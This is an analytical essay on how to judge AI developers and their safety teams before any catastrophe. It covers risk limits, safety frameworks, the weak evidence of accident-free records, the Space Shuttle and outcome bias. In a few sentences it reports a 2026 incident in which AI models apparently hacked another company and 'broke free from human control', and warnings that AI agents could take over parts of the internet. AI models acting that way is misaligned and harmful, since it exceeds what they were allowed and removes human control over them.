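# Judging AI developers and safety teams before any catastrophe has occurred

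## What can be judged before a catastrophe has happened

AI developers are the companies that train and release the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has a safety team that works to estimate a model's risks, reduce them, or veto its release. The disasters that worry these teams most, such as a biological attack that terrorists plan with a model's help, have not happened, so the teams and their companies are hard to judge. A year without such a disaster may mean that a team did good work, that it was lucky, or that the danger has not yet arrived.

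Suppose developer A has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, such as an accident or attack that kills ten thousand people, and developer B has a 5% chance. B is fifty times as dangerous, but it will still avoid a catastrophe in 19 years out of 20 on average. Until one of them causes a catastrophe, their catastrophe records will be identical, and both can truthfully tell their customers, investors and boards that their models have never caused one.

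### Risk, and the moment of judging

A risk estimate gives the probability of a harm of a stated severity over a stated period. The period is necessary because "a 5% chance" means little unless the reader knows whether it covers a year or a decade. Probability and severity of harm come from the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition to the broader one in ISO 31000, which reflects general business use. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones.

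Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected loss. For A that is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year; for B it is 0.05 × 10,000, or 500. A company whose ordinary product killed ten people every year would have the same expected loss as A, but its record would show deaths within a year, while A's would probably show none for centuries. A and B both carry a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, which the expected loss alone does not reveal. Regulators seem aware of this problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that rules about deaths more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value, so that an average does not obscure a rare large accident.

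The other distinction is one of time. To judge a decision ex ante is to judge it by what people could have known before the outcome. To judge it ex post is to judge it with the outcome in view. After a quiet year B looks fine ex post and reckless ex ante. If A has its one-in-a-thousand disaster, the positions reverse, and A's managers may have made the same sensible decisions they would have made in any other year. Psychologists call the resulting error outcome bias: rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it happened to turn out. (Outcomes do carry some information. A catastrophe at a company that claimed a risk of 0.1% is a good reason to doubt the claim.)

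The example supplies the two percentages, but a real judge would not have them, and informed people disagree greatly about such numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report; the researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term route to extinction. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, which falls between A and B, though it covers the whole industry and a far worse event. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers with a background in environmental debates, objects to all such estimates. It calls for analysts to examine the pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that only seem precise. The objection is fair, but it affects some ways of judging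 a developer more than others, because some need an estimate and one does not.

### Three yardsticks

A realised outcome metric measures what has happened, such as deaths, losses or incidents, and needs no estimate of the future. For catastrophes, it is zero for both A and B. People who want more evidence therefore turn to near misses and substitute measures. A near miss, which engineers also call a precursor, is an event that could have become a catastrophe if one or more further things had gone wrong. A substitute measure is anything countable that stands in for the catastrophe, such as test results or small incidents. Either may distinguish A from B sooner than deaths would, provided that it rises and falls with the tail risk.

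A risk budget is the total estimated risk that a developer may take in a period, divided among its activities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical developer that wants to improve its models' coding ability. Better coding also helps attackers, so the developer assigns a larger part of its budget to cyber misuse and has less left for everything else.

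A risk limit is a ceiling on estimated risk, set before the decision it governs. The developer estimates the risk of, say, releasing a model. If the estimate exceeds the ceiling, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

Campos and colleagues use one term, "risk tolerance", for both the ceiling and the budget. The difference matters once a developer makes more than one risky decision in a year, because a ceiling alone lets risk add up over many small decisions, while a budget alone lets the developer take nearly all of the year's risk in one launch. Suppose B's board adopts a budget of 1% a year and a ceiling of 0.5% on any one release. Three releases at 0.4% each stay under the ceiling, but their combined risk is about 1.2% if the risks are independent, so the third exceeds the budget. A single release at 0.8% fits the budget but exceeds the ceiling.

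Both differ from a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers set safeguards. Campos and colleagues give a made-up example. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must reach a certain grade of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage under 1% a year. Here the risk limit is 1% and the capability threshold is 60%. A risk model connects the two by setting out, step by step, how the ability could lead to the harm, with a probability on each step. Campos and colleagues concede that such quantitative links remain hard to establish.

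Developers use capability thresholds because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how people will use it. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds until risk estimates improve. They also list factors that a capability score leaves out, including how many malicious people want to use the model and how well society has prepared. Two developers' models could have identical scores but pose very different risks if only one developer guards its model against theft.

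The field's vocabulary is confusing. Most authors write "risk threshold" when they mean a risk limit, and others write "tolerance" or "appetite". Koessler and colleagues point out that in 2023 OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

Capability thresholds matter because safety frameworks depend on them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The best-known early ones are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework names a few areas of danger, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes a worrying ability in each. The developer tests its models for that ability and, if a model has it, must put stronger safeguards in place before going further. In May 2024, at a summit in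 Seoul, sixteen companies committed to setting out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Campos and colleagues, who reviewed these policies in early 2025, found no developer that stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. In their view, each developer's choice of safeguards still implied a risk tolerance, but most outsiders could not tell what it was. An outsider could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework exactly and still not know whether the company was an A or a B.

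### Who judges, and what depends on the verdict

The board of directors is the judge closest to the company. It can decide what the head of safety earns, who gets promoted, and whether an objection from the safety team can stop a release. Campos and colleagues describe the board as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions specifically with the longer term in mind. Boards vary in how independent they are. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, with a complication over one seat. Thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that reading is right, the people whose decisions most need judging have considerable power over the board that oversees them.

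Regulators can forbid, fine and license, and Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree that they, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. So far, much of the official judging has come after something went wrong. California is one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, and its complaint of November 2026 cites a July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. The state's justice department accuses OpenAI of having "knowingly tested highly cyber-capable AI models without proper oversight and safety measures". This accusation concerns OpenAI's conduct before the incident, but the state made it afterwards, and a developer that tested its models the same way without an incident would probably not have been sued.

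Investors decide what a developer's shares are worth, and so how cheaply it can raise money. When Anthropic published its prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it gave 93 of 335 pages to risk factors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a prospectus covers harm to shareholders, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares, so an investor could price Anthropic correctly and still ignore most of the risk. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Its investors therefore have some reason to consider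 the risks other developers create.

Insurers have to judge a risk before any loss occurs, because they set the premium in advance, and they can refuse to cover it. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the insurance industry as a whole, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The lack of past losses is a separate difficulty, which Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, thinks can be overcome. He points out that the US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The precedent shows that insurers can produce such a price, but it is harder to say whether the price is any good.

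Customers may base their buying decisions on things that have little to do with tail risk. Nolan reports that the prospectus raised a concern that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military and surveillance uses could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. The public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe but has the least information. It can press for laws or withdraw its trust, but only on the basis of what developers disclose.

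If these judges make the mistake of treating B as well as they treat A, or of punishing every developer as though it were B, A is no better off for having spent money and time on precautions.

### The developer and its safety team

Judging a developer does not settle how to judge its safety team. Suppose B's team put the yearly risk at 5%, recorded that estimate, asked for a delay and was overruled. The team did good work, and the company took the risk anyway. Suppose instead that the team told management the risk was 0.1%, and that management would have stopped had it heard 5%. Then the failure is the team's. The two cases look the same from outside, since each involves a release followed by a year without a catastrophe.

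Records of what the team estimated, what it recommended, who decided, and when make it possible to judge the team's advice separately from the decision. Campos and colleagues want the executive who runs the risk process to be a different person from the managers who make the risky decisions, to avoid a conflict of interest. This arrangement also produces separate records of the advice and the decision. A team that can veto a release shares responsibility for it, whereas a team that can only advise should answer for the quality of its advice. Advice can also get lost on the way up, and Campos and colleagues warn that the incentive to report good news at every level of management may leave senior people with a small fraction of the information that bears on risk.

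Disagreement between AI companies and their staff was visible in 2026. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their most advanced internal models could be released safely, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which relied on reporting by Axios. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. A resignation is evidence of disagreement, but it does not show whose estimate of the risk was better, and staff who stay and argue in private leave no public record.

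Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anyone judging the company before a catastrophe would want to inspect those calls.

### The record at the end of 2026

Serious incidents have occurred, but not the catastrophes that safety frameworks exist to prevent. The most prominent incident was the July break-in, which some observers called a "warning shot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. News coverage up to the start of December 2026 showed no mass deaths and no lasting loss of human control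 that anyone had traced to an AI model. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who regards the incidents as real losses of control, said in a November speech that "so far they're occurring in cyberspace" (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

Several people who run these companies expect worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents could take over large parts of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described the year's incidents as early warnings. In October, executives at major AI companies were reportedly preparing for the political fallout of a catastrophic incident within twelve months, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within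 12 Months* (2026). None of these warnings, as reported, included a probability, so they will be hard to score. Twelve months without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against a forecast of near certainty but very weak evidence against a forecast of 5%.

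## How much a record without catastrophe shows

Developer A, with a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, has a 99.5% chance of going five years without one (0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995). Developer B, with a 5% chance each year, has a 77.4% chance, so about 77 out of a hundred companies like B would still have a clean record after five years.

Suppose an insurer doesn't know which of the two companies it is dealing with, so it starts at even odds. It can update those odds with Bayes' rule by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the company is A divided by its probability if the company is B. Here that is 0.995 / 0.774, or about 1.29. Five years without a catastrophe should therefore raise the insurer's estimate of the chance that it is dealing with A from 50% to 56%. An insurer that began 90% sure it was dealing with B would still be 87.5% sure.

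A catastrophe would move the odds much further. B is fifty times as likely as A to have one in any given year, so a single disaster takes even odds to 98% for B. Clean years are weak evidence because both companies produce them nearly all the time, and it would take 59 of them to make the insurer 95% confident that it had A. (The same arithmetic limits anyone who tries to score a safety team's forecasts of 0.1% or 5% against events.)

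### The most that clean years can rule out

Real judges do not have two known percentages to choose between. They can instead ask how high the yearly risk could be before the clean record became surprising. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five years without a catastrophe can't rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk of about 45%, because a company with that risk would still have a one in twenty chance of getting through all five years without one. A judge can believe the risk is much lower, but the reasons must come from something other than the record.

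The same equation gives the number of years without a catastrophe that a developer would need to establish an upper bound on its annual risk. For a bound of 1%, 0.99ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 298 years. A bound of 0.1%, which is A's true risk, would take almost 3,000 years.

Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial is roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The approximation is good enough for about 30 or more trials but poor for fewer.

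| Clean years | Chance that the company is A, from even odds | 95% upper bound on yearly risk | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 95% | useless |
| 5 | 56% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 62% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 82% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 298 | over 99.9% | 1% | 1% |

Both the exact bound and the shortcut assume that the trials are independent and equally risky. For AI, those assumptions are a bigger problem than the small numbers.

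Pooling companies gives a longer record. Ten developers with five clean years each have fifty clean company-years between them, and ten Bs would produce that record only about 8% of the time. The record is therefore fair evidence that the industry isn't made up entirely of Bs, but poor evidence about any one company, since nine As and one B would produce it 74% of the time.

The world's nuclear reactors have together run long enough to test a forecast of how often accidents happen. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern risk analysis of such plants, had predicted one per 20,000. Two of the three accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened within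 the first 4,000 reactor-years, when the observed rate was ten times the prediction. If there had been no core melts, confirming the prediction would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years.

### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their best-known paper. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand identical computers running side by side.

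Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined the ways around this problem and found that none worked. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix faults, still required too much testing. Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. The gain depends on the versions failing independently, which nobody can confirm by experiment at such low failure rates.

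Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that customers often set requirements for critical software near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating that the software meets a requirement than meeting it. A program might be that reliable even though its makers could not prove it by running it. The same could be true of A.

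Driverless cars are an easier case, because fatal crashes are common by comparison. American drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, estimates that demonstrating reliability can take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. The report concludes that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

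A contributor to a system-safety mailing list estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough for crashes of all kinds, most of which are minor. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the test cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers, which would rule out a million miles on dry, empty roads.

### The Space Shuttle

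The Space Shuttle flew its first 24 missions without losing a crew. On the 25th, on 28 January 1986, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of Challenger's solid-fuel boosters, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

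The 24 good flights did little to settle the argument. The chance of such a run was 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were right. The likelihood ratio is 1.27, almost the same as for A and B after five years, so a neutral observer should have moved from even odds to 56 to 44 in the managers' favour. The zero-failure bound for 24 flights is about 12%, so even a loss in every nine flights was consistent with the record.

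NASA's reviewers treated the record as far stronger evidence than that. Feynman found that they often accepted a risk because the Shuttle had flown with it before, and that their standards slowly loosened as a result. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Hot gas had been damaging the booster seals well before Challenger. *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists seal anomalies on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, near misses that a count of lost crews leaves out. On one flight, a seal eroded to a third of the depth at which one had failed in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so there was no safety factor.

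The flight record of solid-fuel rockets was better evidence. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that a little under 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

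NASA's distrust of such numbers went back to the Apollo moon programme. A contractor had put the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely at "less than 5 percent". According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the agency's head feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analyses. Apollo's success was good evidence that the 5% figure was too low. It was no reason to stop estimating risk, though it seemed to vindicate his decision. Jones, who works at NASA, argues that the neglect of risk analysis let the Shuttle's designers accept dangers that Apollo's had avoided, such as putting the crew beside the rockets instead of above them and providing no escape system.

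In 2003 insulating foam punctured Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. When the shuttle programme ended in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two crews, or about one in every 68 flights. The engineers' figure implies 1.35 expected losses over that many flights. Under the managers' figure, the chance of two or more losses was less than one in a million.

NASA later recalculated the Shuttle's risk. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the agency's latest risk model, which incorporated thirty years of flight experience, to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. Published versions of the result differ somewhat. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. Pearlman (2011), citing Florida Today in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights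 and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Either way, even the engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of eight or more. If the newspaper's figures are right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was only about 7%. NASA had been lucky, and some of its managers had taken those successes as evidence that the Shuttle was safe.

Hamlin found that the space shuttle did not become appreciably safer over its first 25 flights, even as its operators gained experience, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk. The risk fell in steps, mostly after the two disasters, and it could also rise. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, in order to comply with a workplace rule, and the risk rose by about 80% because more debris struck the vehicle. Crews kept coming home,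 so the record of losses did not show the increase until Columbia.

The recalculated risk is still a model's estimate, and it includes what NASA learned from the two accidents. The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time". He has a point, since Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed risk study just before Challenger would have put the risk about five times too low. But if the true risk was near 1 in 10, such a study would still have estimated about 1 in 50, while the managers' figure was too low by a factor of ten thousand.

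### When every model is new

The Shuttle programme flew much the same vehicle 135 times. An AI developer replaces its best model often, sometimes within months, and the new model has new capabilities and more users, who connect it to more tools. A year without catastrophe under the old model therefore tested a different risk from the one the new model poses, and the formula for the zero-failure bound no longer applies.

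A developer C might start with a yearly risk of 0.2% that doubles every year as its models improve. Its risk would reach 3.2% in the fifth year, but it would still have a 94% chance of a clean record over the five years. An insurer that began at even odds between A and C would be at 51 to 49 after five clean years. In the sixth year C's risk would be 6.4%, higher than B's, although its record would look as good as any other developer's.

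Old models provide some evidence about new ones, because developers train successive models by broadly similar methods and can carry over what they learn about faults. Rockets offer a precedent. Benjamin and colleagues compared how often several launchers failed in their early flights with the risk attributable to known causes. The early failure rate was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, but about equal to it for the American Delta. Delta's builders had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

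The Thor rocket failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, so its engineers had plenty of failures to learn from. An AI developer that has never had a catastrophe has only smaller faults of its own to learn from, and those lessons help with the next model to the extent that a catastrophe would arise from the same faults.

### Do many deployments make many trials?

A defender of the developers might say that counting years is absurd. Popular models hold enormous numbers of conversations, any of which could go badly wrong, so billions of conversations without a catastrophe should count for far more than five years without one.

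Counting conversations instead of years doesn't lower the bound on the risk of a catastrophe in the coming year. Suppose a developer's models hold a billion conversations a year for five years, and none leads to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk per conversation is 0.6 in a billion. If the models hold another billion conversations in the sixth year, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as 0.6, which corresponds to a 45% chance of at least one. Counting the same record as five years without a catastrophe gives the same bound, because the bound per conversation is a billion times smaller than the bound per year, but each year has a billion conversations. If use grows tenfold in the sixth year, the bound on that year's risk rises.

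The volume does help someone whose own exposure is small. A hospital that plans ten thousand conversations could use the same record to put its chance of setting off a catastrophe below six in a million. The record doesn't give the public the same reassurance, because the public is exposed to all billion conversations.

Even this calculation overstates what the record shows, because it treats the conversations as independent trials of the same thing. They run on a handful of models, and a flaw in one model is present in all of its conversations. Most of the conversations also have nothing to do with the danger. A million requests for recipes provide almost no evidence of what happens when a trained biologist sets out to make a weapon. Martyn Thomas's requirement for road tests, that the trials cover the same conditions, applies with more force when an attacker can look for the conditions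 that testers missed.

For a biological attack, the relevant trials are serious attempts by people who might succeed. If twenty capable groups had tried to get a model's help and all had failed, the upper bound on the next group's chance of succeeding would be about 14%. But nobody outside such groups can be sure how many have tried, and if none have, the clean record is no evidence of how well the safeguards would hold.

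A developer that tracks common harms across a large number of conversations can measure their rates closely and see whether a fix has worked. Something that goes wrong once in a million conversations, for example, will happen about a thousand times in a billion.

### Disasters that would leave no one to count them

In all the cases so far, somebody survives to record the disaster. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that the record misleads in a further way when the disaster could have ended humanity. People can only look back on histories in which they survived, so their past may look safe even if the danger was high. The paper is mainly about natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

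Suppose an eruption had a 50% chance of happening during some past period, and a 90% chance of wiping out humanity if it did. In half of all possible histories it never happens, in 5% it happens and people survive, and in 45% nobody is left to study the rocks. Observers therefore exist in 55% of the histories, and only about 9% of those include the eruption. Geologists who took their own past as a fair sample would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. The error grows as the event gets deadlier, and if the event always kills everyone, every observer sees a record without it, however high the risk was.

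On this view, humanity's survival so far is no evidence that the risk of extinction from AI is low. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because anyone able to check will find that humanity has survived.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that nobody could observe an extinction in their own past but denies that this biases an estimate of the risk. The disagreement is about whether to treat one's own survival as given before weighing the evidence, or as part of the evidence. Suppose someone is forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver that is equally likely to hold one bullet or none, with a fresh spin before each pull, and is alive after five pulls. The player had only a 40% chance of surviving if the gun was loaded and was certain to survive if it was empty, so the player should now be about 71% confident that it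 is empty. This inference is sound even though the player could never have observed the other outcome. Similarly, people were more likely to be here today if the risk of extinction was low than if it was high, so their existence is evidence for low risk.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, at least for a single planet whose survival was in doubt. The question is harder if the universe is so large that some civilisation like ours was bound to survive somewhere, whatever the risk. The answer then depends on disputed rules for reasoning about which of many possible observers one is.

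This dispute has only a limited effect on how to judge AI developers. It doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills ten thousand people, because billions would remain to notice it. For extinction, suppose A's 0.1% and B's 5% were yearly chances of killing everyone. If Thomas is right, five years of survival move even odds to 56 to 44 in favor of the lower risk, as they would for any other disaster. If the anthropic shadow is real, the odds stay at 50 to 50.

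## Judging the decision or judging the result

The argument for ignoring results is that praise and blame should depend on what people control, and managers control their decisions but not their luck. If two developers had the same information and released equally risky models, they made the same decision, and only luck explains why one release ended in catastrophe and the other didn't. A reckless developer that got lucky therefore deserves the same judgment as one that didn't.

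Few people live by this conclusion, even though each step towards it sounds reasonable. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked and who runs over a child. If no child had stepped into the road, the driver would have been just as negligent, but he and everyone else would have blamed him far less. Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where people judge someone partly for things outside that person's control. He didn't think that discounting luck would solve the problem, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face, and a judge who discounted all of that would have very little left to judge. For instance, a developer with no close rival finds it easier to delay a release, but its lack of rivals may not be its own doing.

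Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976, thought that success could sometimes justify a choice in retrospect. His example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. Williams also wrote that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels a special regret that a bystander wouldn't. That regret suggests that a company whose model killed people might owe the victims something even if it had decided well.

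A board deciding whether to trust the same managers with the next release can leave most of this unresolved. It needs to know how they are likely to decide next time, and a result matters to the board only as evidence of that.

### When a result is fair evidence

People judging a decision often don't know everything that the managers who made it knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, accept that the result can be fair evidence of what the managers knew. If a board can't tell how dangerous the managers believed a release to be, a catastrophe should make it suspect that they had warnings they didn't pass on. If the board already has all the information the managers had, it learns nothing more about the quality of that decision from the result. It may still learn that the technology is more dangerous than anyone thought, which is a reason to decide differently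 next time but not to judge the earlier decision more harshly.

If a board is 80% sure from a developer's safety records that the company is A rather than B, a catastrophe should lower that to about 7%. If the company really was A, it could truthfully say that it had decided well and been unlucky, but the board would still be reasoning correctly from the evidence it had.

Results are also harder to fake than good reasons. A company can choose which tests to run and write a persuasive justification afterwards, but it can't easily hide ten thousand deaths. Baron and Hershey think that judging by results makes most sense when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A developer with a lucrative launch at stake has such a motive. But this advantage mostly appears after a catastrophe. B has a 95% chance of getting through the year without one, so it will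 probably have a clean record without faking anything.

### How people rate the same decision

To test whether people give results too much weight, Baron and Hershey described medical decisions to 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania and told them everything the decision-maker knew. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

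The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had let it affect their ratings.

A student might suspect that a physician knew something the description left out, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, the average rating of his decision was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Nobody could have known any more about the wheel, so it is hard to justify the 14-point difference by inferring what he knew from the result.

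These experiments used small groups of students judging invented cases. In the first, the students gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which would have hidden some of the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people, using separate groups so that participants couldn't compare versions, and again found outcome bias. The experiments give good reason to expect the bias in a boardroom, though it may not be the same size there.

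In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to assess a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by chance. Participants rated the manager with the near miss much like the one whose mission had gone smoothly. According to Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought he deserved promotion more than the manager whose mission had failed. An organisation that promotes people this way will put some managers who took risks and got lucky in charge of larger risks.

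Near misses also affected people's own choices. Dillon and Tinsley found that participants who knew of a near miss felt the situation was less risky, and were more likely to choose a risky option, than those who didn't. Pilots may make a similar mistake. PsyPost's *cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about others who had taken off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The participants treated close calls much like safe flights.

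Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, whereas seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged precautions. Organisations may be able to influence how people interpret near misses. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) found that MBA students and NASA staff judged near misses more critically after messages that stressed accountability, the project's importance and caution about risk.

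### Precautions that look like waste

Outcome bias can also affect how people judge cautious decisions. In another version of the roulette experiment, the man took the certain $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. Participants gave his decision an average rating of 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

A developer that delays a release may find itself in his position. Suppose a six-month delay lets B add safeguards that cut its risk for the year from 5% to 0.1%. By the figures used earlier, this reduces the expected loss from 500 deaths to 10. But even without the delay, there was a 95% chance of no catastrophe that year, so the delay probably prevented nothing, though it saves 490 lives on average. The board can't see what would have happened without the delay, but it can see the revenue it lost and perhaps a rival that released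 a similar model without trouble.

Voters seem to undervalue precautions against natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

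Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, or about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage by 0.105% in the next four-year election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the total saving at about $15 per dollar after including later cycles and allowing for interest and for the projects wearing out. That is an average for the projects the government funded, and the best project it passed over would probably save somewhat less. In the 2000 election cycle, the government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness.

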